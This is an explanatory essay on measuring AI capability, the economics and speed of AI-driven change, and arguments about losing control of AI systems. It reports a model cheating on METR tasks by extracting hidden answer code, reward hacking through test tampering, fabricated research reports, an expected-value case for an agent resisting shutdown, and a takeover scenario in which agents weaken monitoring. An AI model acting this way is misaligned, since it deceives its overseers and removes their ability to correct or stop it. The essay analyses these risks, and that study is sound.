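METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to place it on the curve, and by 2026 there were too few of them. METR's set included 31 tasks that it expected to take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the other durations. This is partly why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

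In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on what to do with those attempts:

- If they count as failures, it is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
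- If METR leaves them out, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But a program that only passes the test is useless to an employer who wants working software, so the 270-hour figure is a poor guide to useful work. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

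METR has since extended its tests, and published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

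One explanation is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result. It's harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to recognise. Much of the most valuable work is similarly hard to check, so rapid progress in coding doesn't establish that AI could do most economically valuable work.

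### Evidence from real work

METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition, rarely require careful use of limited resources and seldom penalize mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were too similar to its own staff. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of a professional's work. The human times it uses are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project.

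*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its coding agents complete research tasks for its employees. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These success rates are rising quickly but are well below what METR's horizons would suggest. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the trend doesn't purely reflect better models.

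The gap is wider at 80% reliability. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach that standard on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. METR timed outsiders, and someone who knows a project well might finish as much as ten times faster.

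A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's extrapolated benchmark level in under two years, and the gap would hardly matter to anyone planning for the next decade. Naam's more important claim is that real-world horizons aren't doubling that fast. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Five months is a short period, and a change in the mix of tasks could distort the result, but few other measurements bear as directly on the premise.

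In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real non-coding tasks from her employer, Epoch. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Price matters too, since a company has little reason to automate work that people do for less. METR compared the cost of AI and human work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an estimated human cost of about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and two others made no real progress. At best, AI was cheaper than human work for budgets up to about $3,300. The models started from an entry that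 people had already optimised 78 times, so the easier improvements were gone, but this is often true in mature industries as well.

### Why the economy changes more slowly than the scores

Most jobs still exist despite AI's current abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that this is to be expected of a "normal technology". After a model improves, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which they think takes decades.

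Their main precedent is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

A technology can be widely used and still have little economic effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Use has grown since then, but very unevenly. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. Few employers could justify spending that much on agents for each ordinary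 office worker, so for now cost limits how much AI labour they can use.

Tests also tend to measure the parts of a job that are easiest to score. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law. A lawyer's harder work, such as deciding what to argue in a filing, has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI usually helps professionals modestly and rarely replaces them, although copywriters and translators have lost a substantial number of jobs.

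The comparison with electricity is weakest for the kind of AI that the premise describes. An AI system that could do a remote employee's whole job could use the same email, documents and software as the person it replaced, and could also help redesign the company, whereas a motor couldn't reorganise a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, and that companies won't quickly hand over private data or consequential decisions. Both are good reasons to expect delay, but they are weaker evidence about where the process ends. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that every task people do today might one day be automated. They expect people to move to new tasks by then, including supervising AI, which again assumes that AI won't be better and cheaper at those tasks too.

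### Reliability, long projects and physical work

AI takes longer to put to use in work where a mistake can kill someone, such as hospital care, than in work where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting emails. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of testing and improvement because they had to be safe. AI can eventually do such work, though, and by December 2025 Waymo's driverless cars were giving 450,000 rides a week in the United States.

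The newest models are still inconsistent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would get about 91% right on a single attempt. An analyst with that record would need someone to check every figure. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the same model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

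Errors build up over long projects. If a project consisted of five tasks that each took a person two to four hours, an agent with OpenAI's 46% success rate would complete all five unaided only about 2% of the time, assuming the results were independent. The success rate can be far higher when a person checks each stage and asks for another attempt, which is why many companies use agents under supervision. To replace that person, an AI would have to notice its own mistakes. Marcus points out that software engineers may also oversee projects that last months or years, far longer than any task METR has reliably measured.

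Automation of physical work may lag further behind. 80,000 Hours describes today's robots as very rudimentary, though improving. Boston Dynamics is using Google DeepMind's AI to help its Atlas robots understand their surroundings, and plans to use them in Hyundai factories. Until robots are good enough, the need for human labour limits how much AI can add. If half the labour in a product is physical, automating the other half can at most double what each worker produces. 80,000 Hours replies that AI could design more efficient factories, and that people who lost office jobs could move into physical ones. That would ease the shortage of physical labour, but people would still be doing much of the world's work.

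The evidence so far doesn't show that AI can do most economically valuable work, and on real tasks it is often unreliable even in software. But Qureshi's premise requires only *some* of the most valuable fields, and those that are mostly digital, with results a computer can check, could be automated long before nursing or construction. AI research has many of these features, and METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, mostly because of help from its own AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

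## How fast an AI-driven transformation could be

Of the kinds of work AI might take over early, AI research matters most for speed, because better AI could help build still better AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless the world agrees to slow down. They mean the progress the world would make by about 2125 if it continued at its pace since 1925. The past century's progress included penicillin, the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the computer.

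Some researchers expect an AI-driven transformation to happen in stages. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems build better AI systems. Their research then speeds up science and engineering more broadly, causing a *technology explosion*. If that produces capable robots, they could build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers, causing an *industrial explosion*. One stage could happen without the next. AI software might improve a thousandfold while drug trials take as long as ever, and good designs might go unused because there are no factories to make them.

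### A century in a decade

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling roughly tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, the last two figures imply that the number of AI "researchers" companies could run would grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

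The claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort is based on yearly growth of 2,400% for AI and 4% for humans. The gap looks smaller, though still huge, when measured by doubling time. At these rates, AI research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years, a ratio of roughly 80.

Fast growth in AI's research effort matters little until AI systems can together match the world's ten million or so human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is fairly likely within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, companies have by then run out of electricity for larger training runs, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about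 a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

This wouldn't mean ten million times as many inventions, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade.

If human research effort grew 4% a year, it would rise about fiftyfold in a century. In models where ideas get harder to find, the world needs that growth just to keep its current pace of progress. Doing the same century of work in a decade would take at least ten times as many researchers at every stage, or roughly 500 times today's number by the end, and more if researchers duplicate each other's work.

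Because research also needs experiments and equipment, the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold as a precaution. Its conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of 1,000, even without AI speeding up its own development.

That margin would allow for large errors in the growth rates, but it gives less protection if the calculation is wrong about what is growing. The calculation counts a tenfold fall in the cost of running AI as a tenfold increase in researchers. This is fair if AI can do nearly all the thinking that research involves, but not if AI systems can't tell which questions are worth asking, because every copy would have the same weakness.

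The industrial explosion is more speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's. They expect robots to improve quickly and get cheaper with mass production, just as the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Output could then double every few years or even every few months. They don't think a lack of energy would stop this growth early on, since people use the equivalent of only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But growth would start slowly because people would have to help build the first robots.

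### When AI that improves AI speeds up

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economists usually model this with an equation from Charles Jones, which adds diminishing returns to the kind of loop that Kremer used for population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

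dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how quickly that level rises. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplication: if λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if it is 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

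growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology advances, because A^β keeps rising. Steady growth requires more and more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given stock of chips. If the stock is C, research labour is L = C × A. Software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this for L gives

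growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. This roughly means that each doubling of research effort must more than double efficiency.

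Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the time better software now takes to double training efficiency. The left-hand column below follows from those numbers, with λ exceeding β by 0.39. The other columns show what happens if the two are equal, or if β exceeds λ by the same amount.

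| Time needed | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 3 years 3 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 3 years 4 months | 12.5 years |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times as efficient. By the end of the left-hand column, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the right-hand column, the explosion fizzles in the mathematical sense, but the software still becomes about 500 times as efficient in 12.5 years, which could change a great deal.

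It's unclear from the evidence which column is right. If λ is 1.40, the right-hand column corresponds to an r of about 0.78, which is inside the 90% interval for two of the three research areas. The average λ is also oddly high. In Jones's equation, λ is normally 1 or below because researchers get in one another's way, but at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, the loop would fall just short of accelerating. The two estimates come from the same data, so we can't really change one and keep the other, but the result is clearly fragile.

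Chan and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Computing power grew quickly over the years the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have depended on more chips, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Researchers have also tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth would be in an intelligence explosion.

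When λ is greater than β, A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he argues that a neglected quantity would prevent it, namely the time it takes to go once around the loop. He illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

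Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than three months, about as long as a large training run can take today. From the fourth doubling on, speed would double every three months, growing sixteenfold a year without ever becoming infinite. Ord proves that if there is a minimum cycle time, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't produce a true singularity, however large the improvement per cycle. For people living through it, the lack of a true singularity would make little practical difference.

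### How several loops can reinforce one another

AI could speed up AI research in other ways besides improving software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. The podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?* names three feedback loops in this network: software, hardware and general technology. A fourth loop is economic, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

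Progress in software and hardware can accelerate even if each field's feedback loop is too weak by itself. For progress to accelerate, the speed of research has to rise by a larger percentage than the level of technology. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up software research by 0.4% and hardware research by 0.7%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because a 1% improvement speeds up its own research by less than 1%. But if software improves by 4% and hardware by 3%, software research becomes 4.4% faster and hardware research 3.3% faster, so both fields accelerate.

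In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Ord's point about cycle times applies especially to chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Local politics can also interrupt the economic loop. Residents' opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

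### The work that stays slow

Automating most of a process can speed it up much less than one might expect. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly while the rest stays at human speed. The project now takes 10 days. It can't go more than ten times faster, however good AI becomes at its own part. If AI did its share ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of just over five times. For a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work instantly.

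If a science spends 10% of its time waiting for results, removing all the other work would make it ten times faster, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. But some sciences spend far more than 10% of their time waiting. If half the time it takes to develop a drug is spent watching patients, removing all the other work only doubles the pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress doesn't have to match the slowest field. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials stayed slow. Abundant, cheap AI labour could also let scientists put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the most useful experiments, and people whose other work AI had taken over could run more of them at once. This argument applies well to experiments that can run side by side, but much less to research in which each result determines what to try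 next, or to technologies that need every one of their parts to improve.

Computing power for experiments is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If larger models require proportionally larger experiments, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for chips, and the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion would then be impossible. If small experiments can show what will work at full size, this constraint largely disappears. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but Chan and colleagues say we need more data to settle the question.

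Some parts of AI development can also reach a limit. For example, software that uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely, in which progress jumps when AI becomes good at one part of AI development and then slows until it becomes good at the next. In the near term, they think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as mathematics and coding, than across the whole economy.

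### What the AI companies' own figures show

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from companies that have a commercial interest in it. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did by itself, with only high-level human supervision, also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

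Neither figure measures how much faster Anthropic's models improve. Writing code is only part of research, and people can approve a lot of code that makes little difference. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led, which may bias the ratings.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds the agents worth the computing they use. But the figure measures research inputs rather than results, and a share can easily grow 100-fold if it starts near zero. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that took the company's experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

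Cunningham and colleagues try to use such reports to test whether AI progress is becoming self-sustaining. They estimate that this happens if each point on Epoch's index of general capability adds at least 15% to research productivity. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, but engineers whom Anthropic surveyed for an April 2026 report said it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the 15% that would have made them more than nine times as productive.

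Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. If staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point. But the threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and one of the estimates they list is tenfold. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. They also think the gain per point is probably rising, as it did between the early GPT models and the later ones.

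The same test applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep getting faster even if the company stopped adding people and chips. AI can double the pace of research without setting off an explosion.

Studies of whole research projects have had mixed results. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) set a harder test by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to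 generalise from, but they fit METR's finding that models do worse when the work requires judgement.

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the researchers disagreed about explosive growth, with academics more sceptical of it than people at leading AI companies. This could be because people at the companies have better information, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to work there.

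By September 2026, the idea's supporters included Chan's co-authors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

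OpenAI's hardware can produce about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to a working day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation is simple, but it depends on a harder condition, that AI systems reach expert level.

Chan and colleagues are more careful about the explosion itself. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they agree that the productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold. They argue that an explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for it, but they don't claim that it will happen.

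### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think progress in AI methods is a poor guide to how fast society will change, because faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the work of turning methods into products and reorganising companies around them. In dangerous work, they think safety limits how fast AI can be adopted, because people learn which systems to trust by using them gradually and seeing where they fail.

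Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more AI research necessarily means faster AI progress. The number of papers on AI has been doubling in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas. For decades they sidelined the neural networks that today's systems depend on. AI researchers trained on the existing literature might crowd around the same ideas even more. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might greatly speed up the invention of new methods, but note that developers already rely heavily on AI. They expect its share of the work to keep rising gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off.

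The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group disputes that caution will slow adoption much, pointing out that people in serious jobs already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. It also disagrees, more fundamentally, about where AI matters first. In its scenario *AI 2027*, a company uses its best systems internally to do AI research, a loop that can run without hospitals or banks adopting anything.

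This answer works well for the intelligence explosion, but it is weaker against slow adoption in the rest of the economy. However capable an AI system is, drugs still need approval and factories still have to be built. Both sides could be partly right if a fast explosion in software is followed by decades of uneven change everywhere else. That would be less dramatic than a century of progress in a decade, but some uses, such as hacking or weapons research, need only a few willing adopters.

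### Why speed matters

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier choice.

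If technology advanced ten times faster, people would have less time for each decision, because they can't think ten times faster and institutions have fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, people would make the same decisions, only sooner. To illustrate the difference, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the last century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

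Even an emergency may not shorten those schedules much. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, five months' worth of change would happen during that notice period.

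AI could also speed up the response. Chan and colleagues think defenders might keep pace in largely digital fields such as computer security, where both sides can use AI. Vaccination would be harder to speed up, because AI could design a vaccine quickly but somebody would still have to manufacture and inject each dose. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to help governments, but they think some measures, such as agreements to share power, will be feasible only before an explosion starts.

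Societies had generations to respond to the Industrial Revolution with factory laws, sewers and wider voting rights. If AI made technology advance at ten times the usual pace, a government that needs five years to pass a law would pass it after fifty years' worth of technological change.

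## Losing control of AI systems

Rapid change would be easier to manage if the AI systems behind it reliably did what people wanted. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It differs from deliberate misuse, where an AI system does what someone who intends harm asks.

In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel used the term "loss of control" for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent that evaded its operators for a weekend would fit that description even if they then switched it off. An existential catastrophe would require a loss of control that was permanent and broad enough to decide humanity's future.

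### Four steps to losing control

The usual argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Training may give an AI system goals that its developers didn't intend.
2. Many different goals would give the system a reason to gain resources and to stop people from correcting it.
3. A capable enough system could succeed.
4. Competition may lead developers to deploy such a system anyway.

A *goal* here is just an outcome that a system steers towards in many different situations. It doesn't require feelings or awareness.

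Developers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, by giving it tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score measures the wrong thing, training strengthens the wrong behaviour. For example, a coding agent that earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the score measures the right thing. Suppose a company trains a sales agent only on cases where honest advice also pleases the customer. The agent may learn to be honest or it may learn to please, and the company can't tell which until the agent meets a customer who doesn't want to hear the truth.

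But an agent can have a bad habit without yet having a goal. It might tamper with tests in coding exercises and do nothing similar anywhere else, and its developers could notice the habit and train it away. The argument that people could lose control of AI systems depends on those systems having goals that survive further training and carry over to new situations. A system could keep such a goal if training against bad behaviour only teaches it to avoid the kinds that developers catch.

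The reasoning about resources and correction applies to harmless goals as well as harmful ones. An agent can't finish a long project if somebody switches it off halfway, and more money, computing power or access would usually help it finish. But a reason to resist people isn't always a good enough reason. Suppose an agent aims only to finish its task, and people will switch it off early with probability q. If it accepts this, it keeps running with probability 1 − q. If it resists, it keeps running with probability s, the chance that its resistance works, and otherwise people certainly switch it off. Resisting helps only if

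s > 1 − q.

If people are 20% likely to switch the agent off, it should resist only if its chance of success is above 80%. A weak agent would therefore cooperate whatever its goals were, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how a stronger agent with the same goals would behave. If people are 95% likely to switch the agent off, it should resist if its chance of success is above 5%.

This reasoning is much weaker if the agent's goals are narrow. An agent that aims only to answer the question in front of it gains little by continuing to run afterward. Training might also give a system such a strong aversion to deceiving or overriding people that it wouldn't resist them even if it could succeed. However, companies want agents that can pursue long projects without giving up, so very narrow goals are commercially unattractive.

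To take control, an AI system would have to get past security teams, governments, and probably other AI systems that people use to watch it. It would also need chips and power stations, which people maintain. It might not have to use force if it could make money, persuade people to help, and wait until companies and armies relied on it. Whether other AI systems would protect us depends partly on how much they differ from the one they are watching, because copies of the same model may all share the same fault.

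Competition could lead a company to release a dangerous system because the evidence of danger is likely to be ambiguous. No sensible company would release a system it expected to turn on people, but it might release one with worrying test results that could have an innocent explanation, especially if a rival were a few months behind and seemed less careful. Waiting would shrink the company's lead, while the harm might never happen. Competition can also encourage safety, because customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions, and courts or regulators can make mistakes expensive.

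The argument depends on all four steps, so strong doubt about any one weakens the conclusion. But the steps aren't independent. By the inequality above, an unintended goal that is harmless in a weak system can become dangerous as the system's abilities improve.

### The sudden leap

The best-known early version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). Garfinkel's 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* describes the scenario they share, in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any person or other system. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended. In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip factory tells the system to maximise production, and it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. The owner can't stop it because it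 is so much more capable than he is.

Garfinkel doubted that this resembles how AI develops. It isn't clear why one system should leap so far ahead of all the others. The order of events also looks wrong, because developers use feedback to direct a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, rather than building a highly capable system and then giving it a goal. It also may not matter much that nobody can write down exactly what people want, since machines have learned from training to recognise faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do those things either.

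He also thought the published case was thin for such a large claim. It consisted mostly of one book and some essays, relied on abstract ideas such as "optimization power", and largely predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Many AI researchers who heard a summary found it implausible, though few had written detailed rebuttals. Garfinkel didn't think his objections were decisive, and noted that he wasn't a technical researcher.

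His point about leaps has held up fairly well so far. Several companies have released models of similar ability within months of one another, although an intelligence explosion could still open a large gap between them. He was also right that training can teach machines to handle nuance. Today's language models would easily understand that the factory owner doesn't want the world turned into paperclips.

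That addresses only part of the worry, because a system can understand what its developers want and still pursue whatever earned it a high score. Flying a helicopter is also easy to evaluate, because anyone can see a crash. But if an agent spends a month on research and reports a result it never obtained, its employer might give it a high score, and training would then reward the lie.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a possible route to takeover that is much closer to how AI companies work now. In this scenario, agents inside a company secretly set up their own operation, recruit newer, more capable models, and weaken the monitoring that might expose them. The company hands them more and more of its work, including the development of its next models, until they effectively control it. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the company's systems.

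Although this scenario doesn't require any single system to suddenly become far more capable than the others, it does require the operation to get past every security check and newer models to join it instead of reporting it.

Garfinkel warned that if people stay equally worried about AI while their reasons keep changing, they may be looking for reasons to support a conclusion they have already reached. The shift from scenarios about paperclips to scenarios about AI agents inside a company could be an example, or it could be an ordinary correction, since the technology changed a great deal in between. The newer scenarios have the advantage that parts of them are easier to test, such as whether agents tamper with the systems that score them.

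### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI does people's work more cheaply, that reason disappears. People might still have votes and money to spend, but these could also give them less influence than before.

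In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Businesses produce what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them have because businesses need their work. If AI replaced that work, more income would go to the AI's owners, and businesses would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted.

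People could lose control of AI systems without anyone wanting that to happen. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Young people may not spend years training for a job that AI will probably take, so employers find fewer skilled people and turn to AI sooner. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore think things were going well until quite late.

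Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator today needs some cooperation from the population. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines could ignore its citizens.

The argument about culture is that ideologies have always needed living followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, an ideology could flourish even if it was terrible for people.

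The three areas could also weaken one another. Voters might try to protect their incomes by taxing AI, but companies that had grown rich from AI could pay for lobbying and persuasion against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making each AI system obey its owner isn't enough, because the owners are under pressure as well. They don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

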